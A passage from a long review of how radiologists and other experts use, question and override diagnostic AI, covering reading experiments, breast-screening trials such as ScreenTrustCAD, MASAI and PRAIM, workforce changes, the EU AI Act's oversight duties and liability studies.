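| Dismissed the first reader's flag | 193 | 13 | 94% |
| Added a cancer that the first reader had missed | 20 | 55 | 27% |

If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, dismissals must be right about 95% of the time to be worth making, and additions only about 5%. The additions were therefore well worth making, even though most were wrong, but the dismissals were right slightly less often than required. In ordinary screening, far fewer women have cancer, so dismissals would be right more often and additions less often. The four second readers had 3 to 18 years of experience, but they were too few to compare by seniority.

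### Confidence, marks and explanations

What the AI shows can matter as much as when it shows it. Fogliato's radiologists could see the AI's confidence in every finding as a percentage, and a red triangle appeared beside any finding that reached 60%. Readers who had the AI from the start gave a positive answer for 20% of findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. A few points of confidence can't justify that difference, so the readers must have been responding to the triangle. Among readers who answered before seeing the AI's output, the rate rose from 25% to 40%. Whoever chooses the threshold for a flag therefore influences many diagnoses.

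Confidence is also less useful for settling disputes than might be expected. In the 2021 knee study, weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised accuracy by no more than 0.1 points, and the more confident radiologists were only slightly more accurate. Confidence worked much better in Papale's experiment, but that experiment used a simulated AI designed to have reliable confidence. Letting the most confident party decide would give the decision to a model that is often confident when wrong, like those tested on RadLE 2.0.

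A marked region gives the reader something to check, but how well this works depends on what is marked. Sossavi's second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large benign calcifications (calcium deposits), which are easy to recognise, but only 21% of those over benign masses. An expert's advantage should be greatest with the masses. Gaube's 2023 experiment with arrows included only correct advice, so it can't show whether arrows make wrong advice more persuasive.

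*Rams, hounds and white boxes* reports that written or visual explanations had no effect or a harmful one, a result it calls the "white-box paradox". Explanations are supposed to help the reader see when the AI is wrong, but a plausible one can also make a mistake more convincing.

Language models allow a richer exchange because their output depends on what the user writes. The user's skill can therefore also affect the output, as it did in Schramm's brain MRI experiment. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (2026) describes a reading test in which the output also depended on written input. DeepSeek-R1 received a radiologist's written findings and clinical information, then drafted a diagnosis and its reasoning for three junior and three senior radiologists. The model could not detect a lesion that nobody had described. The readers saw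 the diagnosis and the reasoning together, so the test can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer.

### Keeping the two apart until they disagree

The majority vote in the knee study involves no communication in Kasparov's sense. The first reader never sees the AI's answer, and the second doesn't know there was a disagreement. *Five Degrees of Separation* calls this arrangement "displacement" and compares it with showing readers the AI's answer immediately and with showing it after they have given a first answer. Displacement was most accurate for knee MRI (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%). For electrocardiograms, showing the AI's answer immediately was most accurate (82%).

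In the knee experiment, 14 radiologists used a simulated AI under two of the three arrangements but were not observed under displacement, so the researchers seem to have calculated the displacement percentage from readings made without the AI.

Unlike asking the first reader to reconsider, displacement doesn't depend on how well that reader judges when to give way to the AI. When a reader and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, and under displacement the team gets the case right if the fresh reader does. Suppose the first reader is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent mistakes. They will disagree on 26% of cases, and the AI will be right in 69% of those. The team will be right on 80% of all cases if the first reader never gives way, and on 90% if the first reader always does. With a fresh reader who is also right 80% of the time, the team will be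 right on 92.8%.

In practice, the fresh reader gets the harder scans. The radiologist with the casting vote was right on only about 70% of the disputed examinations, an estimate derived from the accuracy and efficiency figures in the 2021 study. The estimate is the same for the five weaker and the five stronger radiologists, so the slightly better readers in this group were no better at settling disagreements.

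### The proposal to separate the roles

In July 2025 two well-known advocates of medical AI argued in *Radiology* for giving up assisted reading as the normal arrangement. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises their editorial, "Beyond Assistance". Its writers are Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, and Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, who also worked on Yu's study of 140 radiologists. They argue that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, and so both disregard it and rely on it too much. They propose three ways of dividing the work:

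- The AI goes first and prepares the case, for example by gathering the clinical background from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first and interprets the scan, and the AI then writes the report and recommends follow-up.
- The department sorts the cases, leaving some to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both.

A department could switch between having the AI read first and having the doctor read first. Rajpurkar's example is a trauma centre where the AI reviews chest X-rays first overnight and the doctor goes first when teaching residents.

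The experiments on displacement support part of this, because they suggest that independent opinions are more useful than mixed ones. The delegation policy that Agarwal and colleagues calculated from their own data also supports part of it. But in the first two models, the radiologist and the AI still rely on each other's work, only at a different stage. If the AI's summary of the records leaves out last year's lung operation, the radiologist has no reason to suspect the omission. A report that the AI writes from the radiologist's findings still needs to be checked for omissions.

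A more serious weakness of the third model, which tuberculosis screening shares, is that nobody catches the disease in a scan that the AI clears by mistake. The premise that assistance fails also does not hold everywhere. In *Rams, hounds and white boxes*, readers who saw the AI's answer did better than either the readers or the AI did alone.

Topol and Rajpurkar are themselves cautious about the evidence. They want pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes, and clinical certification for the AI beyond regulatory approval. Topol told RSNA that it is too early for a definitive assessment.

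### Changing the protocol or changing the person

For the ten radiologists in the knee study, the protocol mattered more than the reader's skill. Replacing a weaker reader with a stronger one raised accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, while giving the weaker reader an AI and a colleague with a casting vote raised it to 87.0%. Changing only the order in which people saw the AI had a much smaller effect, about one point in Fogliato's experiment. The large gains came from adding an independent opinion. Cabitza and colleagues found that a vote among three radiologists also beat a single radiologist, so some of these gains don't require AI.

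When readers come from different professions, who they are probably matters more than how they use the AI. In Ho's pneumothorax experiment, everyone used the same AI in the same way, and the radiologists still scored highest. No study has tried a voting protocol with nurses, but the formula gives a rough estimate. If each nurse is right 70% of the time, each professor 93% and the AI 90%, all with independent mistakes, two nurses voting with the AI would be right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. Two professors voting with it would be right 98.2% of the time.

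A mixed arrangement may be the most useful. If the nurse reads every scan and the professor reads only those on which the nurse and the AI disagree, the team is right on 94.6% of scans, slightly more than the professor alone, and the professor reads about a third of the scans. If the professor is right on only 85% of the disputed scans, because they are harder, the team's accuracy falls to 91.9%, still above the AI's but no longer above the professor's.

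## Screening programmes, hospitals and other workplaces

Radiologists read images differently in experiments than they do at work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists in an experiment flagged 59% of 758 mammograms as suspicious without AI. Radiologists had flagged 34% of the same mammograms during ordinary screening. Half of the women in the experiment had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in a typical screening programme. Records from working services are therefore useful, even though conditions there are less closely controlled.

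Breast screening has the best records. European programmes usually use double reading, and other radiologists then decide the doubtful cases. If a programme adds an AI as another reader, its records show how often experts reject the AI's opinion and how many cancers they find when they accept it.

### Flags that only the AI raised

The closest field test of experts challenging an AI is the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes how two radiologists and a commercial AI read each mammogram without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists held a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, and they could see the AI's score and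 the outlines it had drawn. All 11 of the hospital's breast radiologists took part in the trial. They had between 5 and 32 years' experience, with a median of 17, and whoever was free attended the consensus meeting.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, then counted what the meetings did with each kind of flag among 54,991 women:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers | Share of recalled women with cancer |
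|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

The first two rows cover mammograms that only one of the three readers had flagged. The consensus meetings recalled women three times as often when that reader was a radiologist as when it was the AI, yet cancer was more than six times as common among the recalled women whom only the AI had flagged. This suggests that the radiologists needed a mammogram to look more suspicious before they acted on the AI's flag than before they acted on a colleague's.

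The averages do not prove this, however. To compare the radiologists' thresholds for recall, one would need to know how likely cancer was in the *least* suspicious women whom the meetings recalled. Suppose that 15 of the 86 women flagged only by the AI had obvious tumours. The other 71 would then have had four cancers between them, or 5.6%, which is not far from the 3.4% for a single radiologist's flags. A few obvious tumours could therefore produce much of the gap even if the radiologists used nearly the same threshold for both groups.

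The 22% also doesn't apply to the 1,800 women whose AI flags the radiologists dismissed at the meetings. If it did, about 400 of them would have had cancer, far more than the 235 cancers in the whole table. The radiologists presumably recalled the more suspicious cases and dismissed the rest. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, dismissing all 1,800 flags did more good than harm as long as fewer than about 86 of the women had cancer. Even if the radiologists were right to dismiss most of the AI's flags, they may still have dismissed too many.

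The radiologists were much more willing to act on their own suspicions than on flags from the AI alone. They recalled 623 women whom the AI had not flagged and found 18 cancers, which is 34 false alarms per cancer. Flags from the AI alone led to fewer than four false alarms per cancer. If missing a cancer is again counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the recalls without the AI's support did more harm than good on average. But the AI scored only the images, and some of these women may have reported a lump, which is a good reason to recall someone whatever the mammogram shows.

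### Why the radiologists dismissed the AI's flags

Professional pride is one possible explanation, but the 2023 report offers another. The radiologists at the meeting knew that two colleagues had already found nothing on the mammogram, which may have made them more likely to dismiss the flag. The signs may also have been harder for a person to see. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers acknowledge this, rather than mistrust, could explain the lower recall rate.

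A radiologist who had flagged a mammogram might attend the meeting and argue for a recall, but the AI could provide only a score and an outline. In all 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged, its outline matched where the biopsy found the tumour, so it had not flagged them simply by chance.

The radiologists' challenges to the AI were useful overall because they reduced false alarms. Across the 55,581 women in the main analysis, the AI flagged 3,162 mammograms, and the meetings recalled 861 of those women. A supervisor who accepted every flag would have recalled more than three times as many. One radiologist and the AI led to 261 cancer diagnoses and 1,556 recalls, compared with 250 diagnoses and 1,629 recalls for two radiologists.

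British readers dismissed the AI's flags just as readily. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, senior readers took an additional look at 1,345 mammograms that an AI had flagged. They recalled 55 women (4.1%) and found 11 cancers. The share of recalled women with cancer, 20%, was close to the 21.9% for the centre's routine recalls, so there is no sign here that the senior readers held the AI to a stricter standard than one another.

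They also had a good reason for many of their dismissals. They rejected over half of the flags after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not take into account. A stricter threshold for the AI would have spared them some of this work. In a simulation, it reduced the number of flagged mammograms from 1,345 to 896 and still led to the detection of 10 of the 11 cancers.

Some dismissed flags turn out to be cancer. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used the records of 50,000 women from two British centres, followed for long enough to show who later developed cancer. Twenty-two readers decided the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. They corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancer appeared at or before the next screening. Warren and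 colleagues still found that using AI in place of the second reader was no worse than using two human readers, within a margin of 5%.

Using AI this way also changes which staff a programme needs. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* calculated the effect of replacing one of the two human readers in British screening with AI. First and second readings by people fell by 46%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. In the British services where radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration, AI would reduce the work open to experienced staff and add to the work reserved for more senior readers.

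### MASAI in Sweden

In the MASAI trial, AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but not whether to recall the woman. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

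The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to read the images themselves before turning on the AI's marks, which showed where the suspicious areas were. The researchers hoped that a low score would make radiologists slower to raise a false alarm and that a high score would make them slower to dismiss a cancer.

Sixteen breast radiologists read the mammograms, and all but two had more than five years' screening experience. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same radiologists worked with and without the AI.

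| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The software marked 655 mammograms as the riskiest, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 38.9% of the women and did not recall the other 400 or so. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' final say with keeping false alarms low.

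A screening trial also has to count interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include some tumours that the readers missed. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI was no more than 20% worse, but does not show that it was better. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

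Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so may be tumours found a round early, which could save lives, or slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Either kind raises the measured sensitivity. Reassuringly, AI did not increase the number of low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, but later screening rounds will provide better evidence.

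MASAI is the strongest evidence that experienced radiologists and AI can work well together under a good procedure. It doesn't show whether less experienced readers would have done as well, because the researchers did not assign readers by seniority and hardly any of the 16 were new to screening. Part of the benefit may have come from practice with this AI. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest this difference could reflect learning, but it could also be chance.

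Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told AuntMinnieEurope (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*) that her team was running the AI on the control group's mammograms to study the radiologists' behaviour more directly. Comparing mammograms with similar scores across the two groups would show whether seeing a low score prevents false alarms and seeing a high one prevents misses.

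### PRAIM in Germany

The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered many more radiologists. It analysed 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites, and excluded no radiologist for lack of experience. Two radiologists read each mammogram. If either found it suspicious, they held a consensus conference with at least one head radiologist, so a senior person always took part in decisions about doubtful cases.

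The AI labelled 57% of the mammograms "normal" and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. The remaining mammograms got no label or alert. If a radiologist judged a mammogram in the safety-net group to be clear, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. This is a version of having the doctor answer first, but the doctor saw the AI's finding only after clearing a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious.

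After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The safety net alerted radiologists to 2,233 mammograms that they had called clear. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women who had cancer.

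The radiologists took the alerts seriously, spending a median of 99 seconds on mammograms in the safety net, compared with 16 seconds on those labelled normal. They were also more willing to change their minds than Fogliato's veterinary radiologists, who hardly ever revised a recorded answer. A rare alert that marks one spot and requires a response may be more persuasive than a list of the AI's findings.

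The radiologists' challenges to the "normal" label were less productive. In the AI group, they sent 8,032 mammograms with that label to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls. These found 20 cancers, with 94 false alarms for each one. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Kasparov's advice to leave the machine alone looks good here, unless one thinks a missed cancer is more than 94 times as bad as a false alarm. But a programme could follow that advice whoever its readers were.

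PRAIM's main weakness is that the radiologists chose, for each mammogram, whether to use the AI's viewing software. Some used it for mammograms the AI had labelled normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI's software lacked tools they wanted for difficult cases. This shifted cancers into the group without AI. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so much of the reported difference depends on the correction. The researchers tested the correction in several ways and got similar results. Staff of Vara, which makes the AI, took part in the study.

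The four programmes make it possible to compare how often radiologists acted on an AI's flags:

| Study | Which flags | Share of all mammograms | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | Additional flags for senior readers | 12.4% | 4.1% | 20% |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Flags from the AI only | 3.4% | 4.6% | 22% |
| PRAIM | Alerts after a radiologist saw nothing | 0.9% | 24% | 38% |
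| MASAI | Highest-risk mammograms | 1.2% | 38.9% | not reported |

Radiologists acted on a larger share of the flags where the AI flagged fewer mammograms. The rows are not fully comparable, since MASAI's flags include tumours that the radiologist would have noticed anyway, but the AI's threshold may explain much of the difference between 4% and 39%. A department that finds its experts too dismissive should therefore check how many false alarms they receive before attributing the problem to temperament.

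### iKang's smaller, more senior workforce

iKang, a Chinese company that runs more than 150 medical check-up centres, has made the opposite choice to Kasparov's. It reads 7 to 8 million images a year, mostly CT scans and X-rays. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, a University of Hong Kong case study by Gong, Li and Liu (2026), describes how the company reorganised the work.

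Each centre used to have its own two or three radiologists, who divided the images between them and did not check each other's readings. The company tried AI at a few centres in 2021 and extended it to the rest in 2025. The AI now reads each image first and marks suspicious areas. A radiologist, usually in one of 16 regional centres, then checks the marks, looks over the rest of the image and makes the final judgement.

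The number of radiologists fell from 400 to 160. iKang chose whom to keep based on ability, past performance, attitude, error rate, reliability and seniority, and those who stayed tended to be more experienced. It raised their pay, checked a sample of their readings, penalised errors and rewarded sustained accuracy. One executive described sending scans to a regional centre as "borrowing the brain of someone much, much better."

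The claims about accuracy come from the company, and the case study gives no error rates. Its summary says that accuracy stayed the same, while its results section says that missed diagnoses and misreadings fell. The company also says that complaints, which were already few, fell by about half. Customers rarely know that a radiologist has missed something, so complaints are a poor measure of accuracy.

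The workload gives some reason to want better evidence, because a busy radiologist who relies on the AI's marks may search the rest of the image less carefully. At 8 million images a year, the average per radiologist rose from 20,000 to 50,000. iKang estimates that AI halved the reading time, which would account for a rise to 40,000. The other 10,000 must have come from fuller working days or something else the case study doesn't describe.

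Gong and colleagues describe how iKang introduced AI and, at the same time, kept its better radiologists, put them in the same place, paid them more and audited their work. Even if accuracy did improve, those other changes might have reduced mistakes without the AI. The case shows that one large employer considered senior judgement the scarce resource once AI had taken over the first reading, but it does not show that the employer was right.

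### Doctors who questioned the AI and used it

A study of an American hospital found nearly the reverse of Kasparov's assumption that challenging a machine prevents people from working with it. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments, each using AI for a different task: looking for lung cancer, looking for breast cancer, and estimating the age of children's bones. In all three, the AI often disagreed with the radiologist's first judgement and gave no reasons, which left the doctors less certain.

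The radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly worked the AI's results into their final judgements by questioning them. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they tried to work out what it might have responded to and how that related to what they knew. The researchers call these habits "AI interrogation practices". Radiologists in the other two departments did not develop these habits or make the AI's results part of their decisions.

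So a challenge can prompt further examination as well as end the discussion. The lung radiologists could not ask the software to explain its result, but they could return to the scan with a more specific question. This takes time and enough knowledge to guess what the AI has detected. An experienced nurse without training in reading scans would find it hard to make that guess.

The study did not establish that questioning the AI made diagnoses more accurate. The departments were not divided by seniority, but they did have different tools and tasks, and these may have determined how much the doctors could learn by questioning the results. It is easier to look again at a marked spot in a lung than to work out why software estimates the age of a child's hand as 11 instead of 12.

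### IT support and medical coding

Two studies from outside radiology address Kasparov's point about experience more directly. *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (Allen and Choudhury, 2022) compared how well the same IT support workers at a company solved problems by hand and with a tool that gave algorithmic advice.

The benefit of the tool first rose with experience and then fell, and only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with it. Allen and Choudhury attribute this to two opposing effects of experience. Experience makes people better at spotting the tool's mistakes, but each further year adds less to that ability. Experience also makes them more reluctant to accept good advice, and eventually the reluctance outweighs the ability.

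This is the best support for Kasparov's remark from any workplace. A worker with moderate experience resembles Kasparov's partner with "decent knowledge", and the most experienced workers did reject good advice, although they were the best equipped to improve on the tool. The reasons they gave in interviews had less to do with pride than with feeling more accountable for what might go wrong if they accepted the advice. If the same is true of professors, a hospital could change their behaviour by changing who answers for an error, without replacing them with nurses.

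Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2024), in *Friend or Foe?*, studied medical coders, who turn patients' charts into standard codes. The researchers built an AI for this work at a publicly traded company and examined its effect on productivity chart by chart. They separated how much of the specific task a worker had done from how senior the worker was, two kinds of experience that people often treat as one.

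Workers who had done more of the task gained more from the AI, but senior workers gained less than their junior colleagues. Further analysis pointed to lower trust in the AI among senior workers, which probably came from their broader responsibilities. On this evidence, the best partner for an AI has handled many similar cases and has few other duties. A subspecialist who reads mammograms all day could fit that description as well as an experienced nurse does, but a nurse who rarely reads scans would fit it poorly.

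Doctors may also distrust computers because of the bad alerts they have seen. Electronic records have warned them about drug interactions and similar dangers for decades, and Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that doctors typically override about half of these warnings. Doctors who have practised longer have had to dismiss more bad alerts, and they may carry the habit over to an imaging AI that deserves more attention.

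Both studies measured how much workers gained from the tool, not who did the best work with it. Mistakes in support tickets and billing codes also differ from mistakes in reading scans in how quickly they come to light and how much harm they do. These results make it more plausible that senior radiologists resist good advice, but the experiments with radiologists are more direct evidence, and in those, years of practice mostly did not predict who benefited.

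### What field records cannot settle

Apart from GEMINI, which gave the AI's flags to senior readers, none of the screening studies assigned readers by seniority. ScreenTrustCAD used whoever was available, MASAI divided sessions by dice, and PRAIM let radiologists decide when to use the AI. AI-STREAM compared specialists with general radiologists, but the general radiologists' readings were not used to decide what happened to the women.

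Nor could a hospital settle the matter by comparing its senior and junior readers' records, because seniors usually get the harder cases. Take two invented readers who each use the AI on 100 scans:

| | Right on routine scans | Right on difficult scans | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 98% (reads 20) | 80% (reads 80) | 83.6% |
| Junior | 97% (reads 90) | 70% (reads 10) | 94.3% |

The senior reader is better at both kinds of scan but looks much worse overall. Adjusting for difficulty would help if difficulty were well recorded, but much of what makes a scan difficult, such as a faint edge or an unusual history, is never entered in a database.

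Changes over time create a similar problem in before-and-after studies. After the practices that McCabe and colleagues studied adopted their AI workflow, the general radiologists' recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%, and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The AI may have caused both changes, but the earlier mammograms date from September 2021 to May 2022 and the later ones from August to December 2022, and the women screened in those periods may have differed.

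The most important gap is in the outcomes of dismissed AI flags, which rarely lead to a biopsy. The Stockholm researchers planned to check for cancers after 23 months in the women whose flags were dismissed. Nobody can calculate how often senior experts are right to override the AI in practice until such follow-up covers a large number of dismissed flags and records who dismissed each one.

Comparing two kinds of supervisor in this way would take a very large study. ScreenTrustCAD screened about 55,000 women and produced 1,886 flags from the AI alone, which led to the detection of 19 cancers. Had the hospital sent half of these flags at random to senior radiologists and half to less specialised staff, each group would have had about 940 flags and an average of nine or ten cancers to find. If one group had found 12 and the other seven, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

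## Law, liability and professional guidance on who may supervise

A hospital that wanted an experienced nurse to supervise its AI would first have to check whether the law allowed it. AI laws set out what an overseer must be able to do, and older medical laws determine who may report on an image. The medical laws are a much bigger obstacle to Kasparov's proposal.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

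The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. The Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that device before it goes on sale. This covers most software that helps diagnose disease.

Article 14 governs how manufacturers design these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

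- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). It doesn't require them to be doctors or to have a minimum number of years in practice. Hospitals remain free to organise their own staff, subject to other EU and national law.

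A nurse could therefore qualify. Kasparov values her because she will seldom override the machine, but that wouldn't qualify her under the Act, which requires an overseer who can override it when necessary. If she left the AI alone because she couldn't see its mistakes, she would be a poor fit for "competence". If she saw a mistake but hospital policy required her to defer to the AI, she would lack "authority".

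The competence required probably depends on the job, since Article 14 ties oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Someone who applies a fixed threshold and sends patients for a laboratory test needs different skills from someone who decides whether a shadow is a tumour. The manufacturer can also limit who supervises, because hospitals must follow the instructions for use. If those instructions reserve a tool for radiologists, a hospital can't give the job to a nurse, despite its freedom to organise its own staff.

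The Act's list mentions automation bias (giving the AI's advice too much weight) but not automation neglect (giving it too little). The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment seemed to show neglect, and warning such readers against relying on the AI could make them neglect it further.

The Act doesn't require a second reader for scans either. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, it normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Europe's breast screening programmes use two readers for reasons unrelated to the Act.

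Hospitals must also monitor the AI and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be too short to judge an overseer's decisions in breast screening, where the Stockholm researchers planned to wait 23 months to find out which dismissed flags had marked cancers. A hospital that wants to know how well its nurses or professors override the AI should keep the records much longer.

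### When the EU duties begin

These duties do not yet bind hospitals that use diagnostic AI. They were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, moved the date to 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. The July 2026 text reproduced in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* still includes the duty to assign competent overseers.

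If a tool is in use before August 2028, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Manufacturers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, and this deadline may apply to many public hospitals. A private clinic could keep using an unchanged tool from 2027 without ever coming under Article 26.

The Omnibus also softened a training duty that already applies. Employers previously had to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough, and now must take measures to help them develop that understanding.

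The 2028 date may not apply to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting them from the Act's default high-risk requirements. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the requirements would then apply only if the Commission adopted a further act imposing them. Parliament and the Council rejected that change in the Omnibus, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, but it remains part of a separate reform of device law.

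On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements duplicated in the AI Act and medical device law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee also wants medical institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The committee's position isn't law, but if the reform passes, the duty to appoint a competent overseer may move from the AI Act to device law.

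### Who may report in Britain and the United States

British law allows people other than doctors to interpret X-rays and CT scans. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require somebody with adequate training and the employer's authorisation to evaluate each image and record the result. Trained radiographers can therefore issue reports, and some emergency nurses can interpret X-rays of minor injuries. The regulations don't cover MRI and ultrasound, which don't use ionising radiation, so for these employers rely on professional standards and their own policies.

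In the United States, each state decides who may practise medicine, and interpreting a scan usually counts as medical practice. Radiographers don't issue diagnostic reports. Some states let nurse practitioners, who have advanced training, interpret certain images, but using AI doesn't authorise other nurses to do a radiologist's work. Federal rules are stricter for mammography, where the Mammography Quality Standards Act requires the interpreter to be a licensed doctor who has specific training and keeps reading a minimum number of mammograms.

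In both countries, acting on an AI alert is easier to delegate than reporting a scan. A nurse who sees a scan flagged for a possible brain bleed can call a doctor at once without having to decide whether the flag is right.

Some device labels include non-specialists among the intended users. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised OsteoDetect, which marks wrist fractures on X-rays, for users including clinicians in primary care and emergency medicine. The software was meant to support their own review of the image, not replace it. Labels for mammography AI typically specify physicians who interpret mammograms. A label doesn't license anyone to report images, so a nurse needs both a tool intended for nurses and permission to report.

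*National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published by the British device regulator, the MHRA, sets out the commission's 44 recommendations from September 2026, which include authorising devices in stages and monitoring them more closely once they are in use. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). A Health Bill would also let the MHRA license AI devices directly, but the details will come in later regulations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). These changes affect how Britain approves and monitors devices, and they don't qualify nurses to report scans.

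#### What the professional bodies want

The professions have disagreed about reporting by non-radiologists since before modern AI. Britain's Society of Radiographers regards reporting as an established part of its members' work. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts it within teams, but doesn't see reporting radiographers as substitutes for radiologists. The American College of Radiology opposes letting people who are not doctors interpret images.

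Each professional body has an interest in the answer because the rules affect its members' jobs. But the radiologists' caution also has some experimental support, since non-specialists mostly did worse than radiologists and were usually tested on one narrow question. The radiographers can reply that those experiments seldom included colleagues fully trained in reporting.

There is more agreement about AI. The Royal College contributed to the Commission's work. *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* reports that the public supports AI in healthcare only with strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about when it is used. This finding does not settle who should provide that oversight.

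### Mock juries and missed findings

Whoever signs the report may have to defend it in court. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how an AI's opinion affects that defence. They asked more than 1,300 American adults to read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied at random whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the disease. Roughly these shares of participants sided with the patient:

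| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the disease | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged the disease | 73% | 79% |

Overruling a correct flag raised the share who blamed the radiologist by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. An AI that made the same mistake did not clearly protect the radiologist, because the small differences from the first row could be due to chance.

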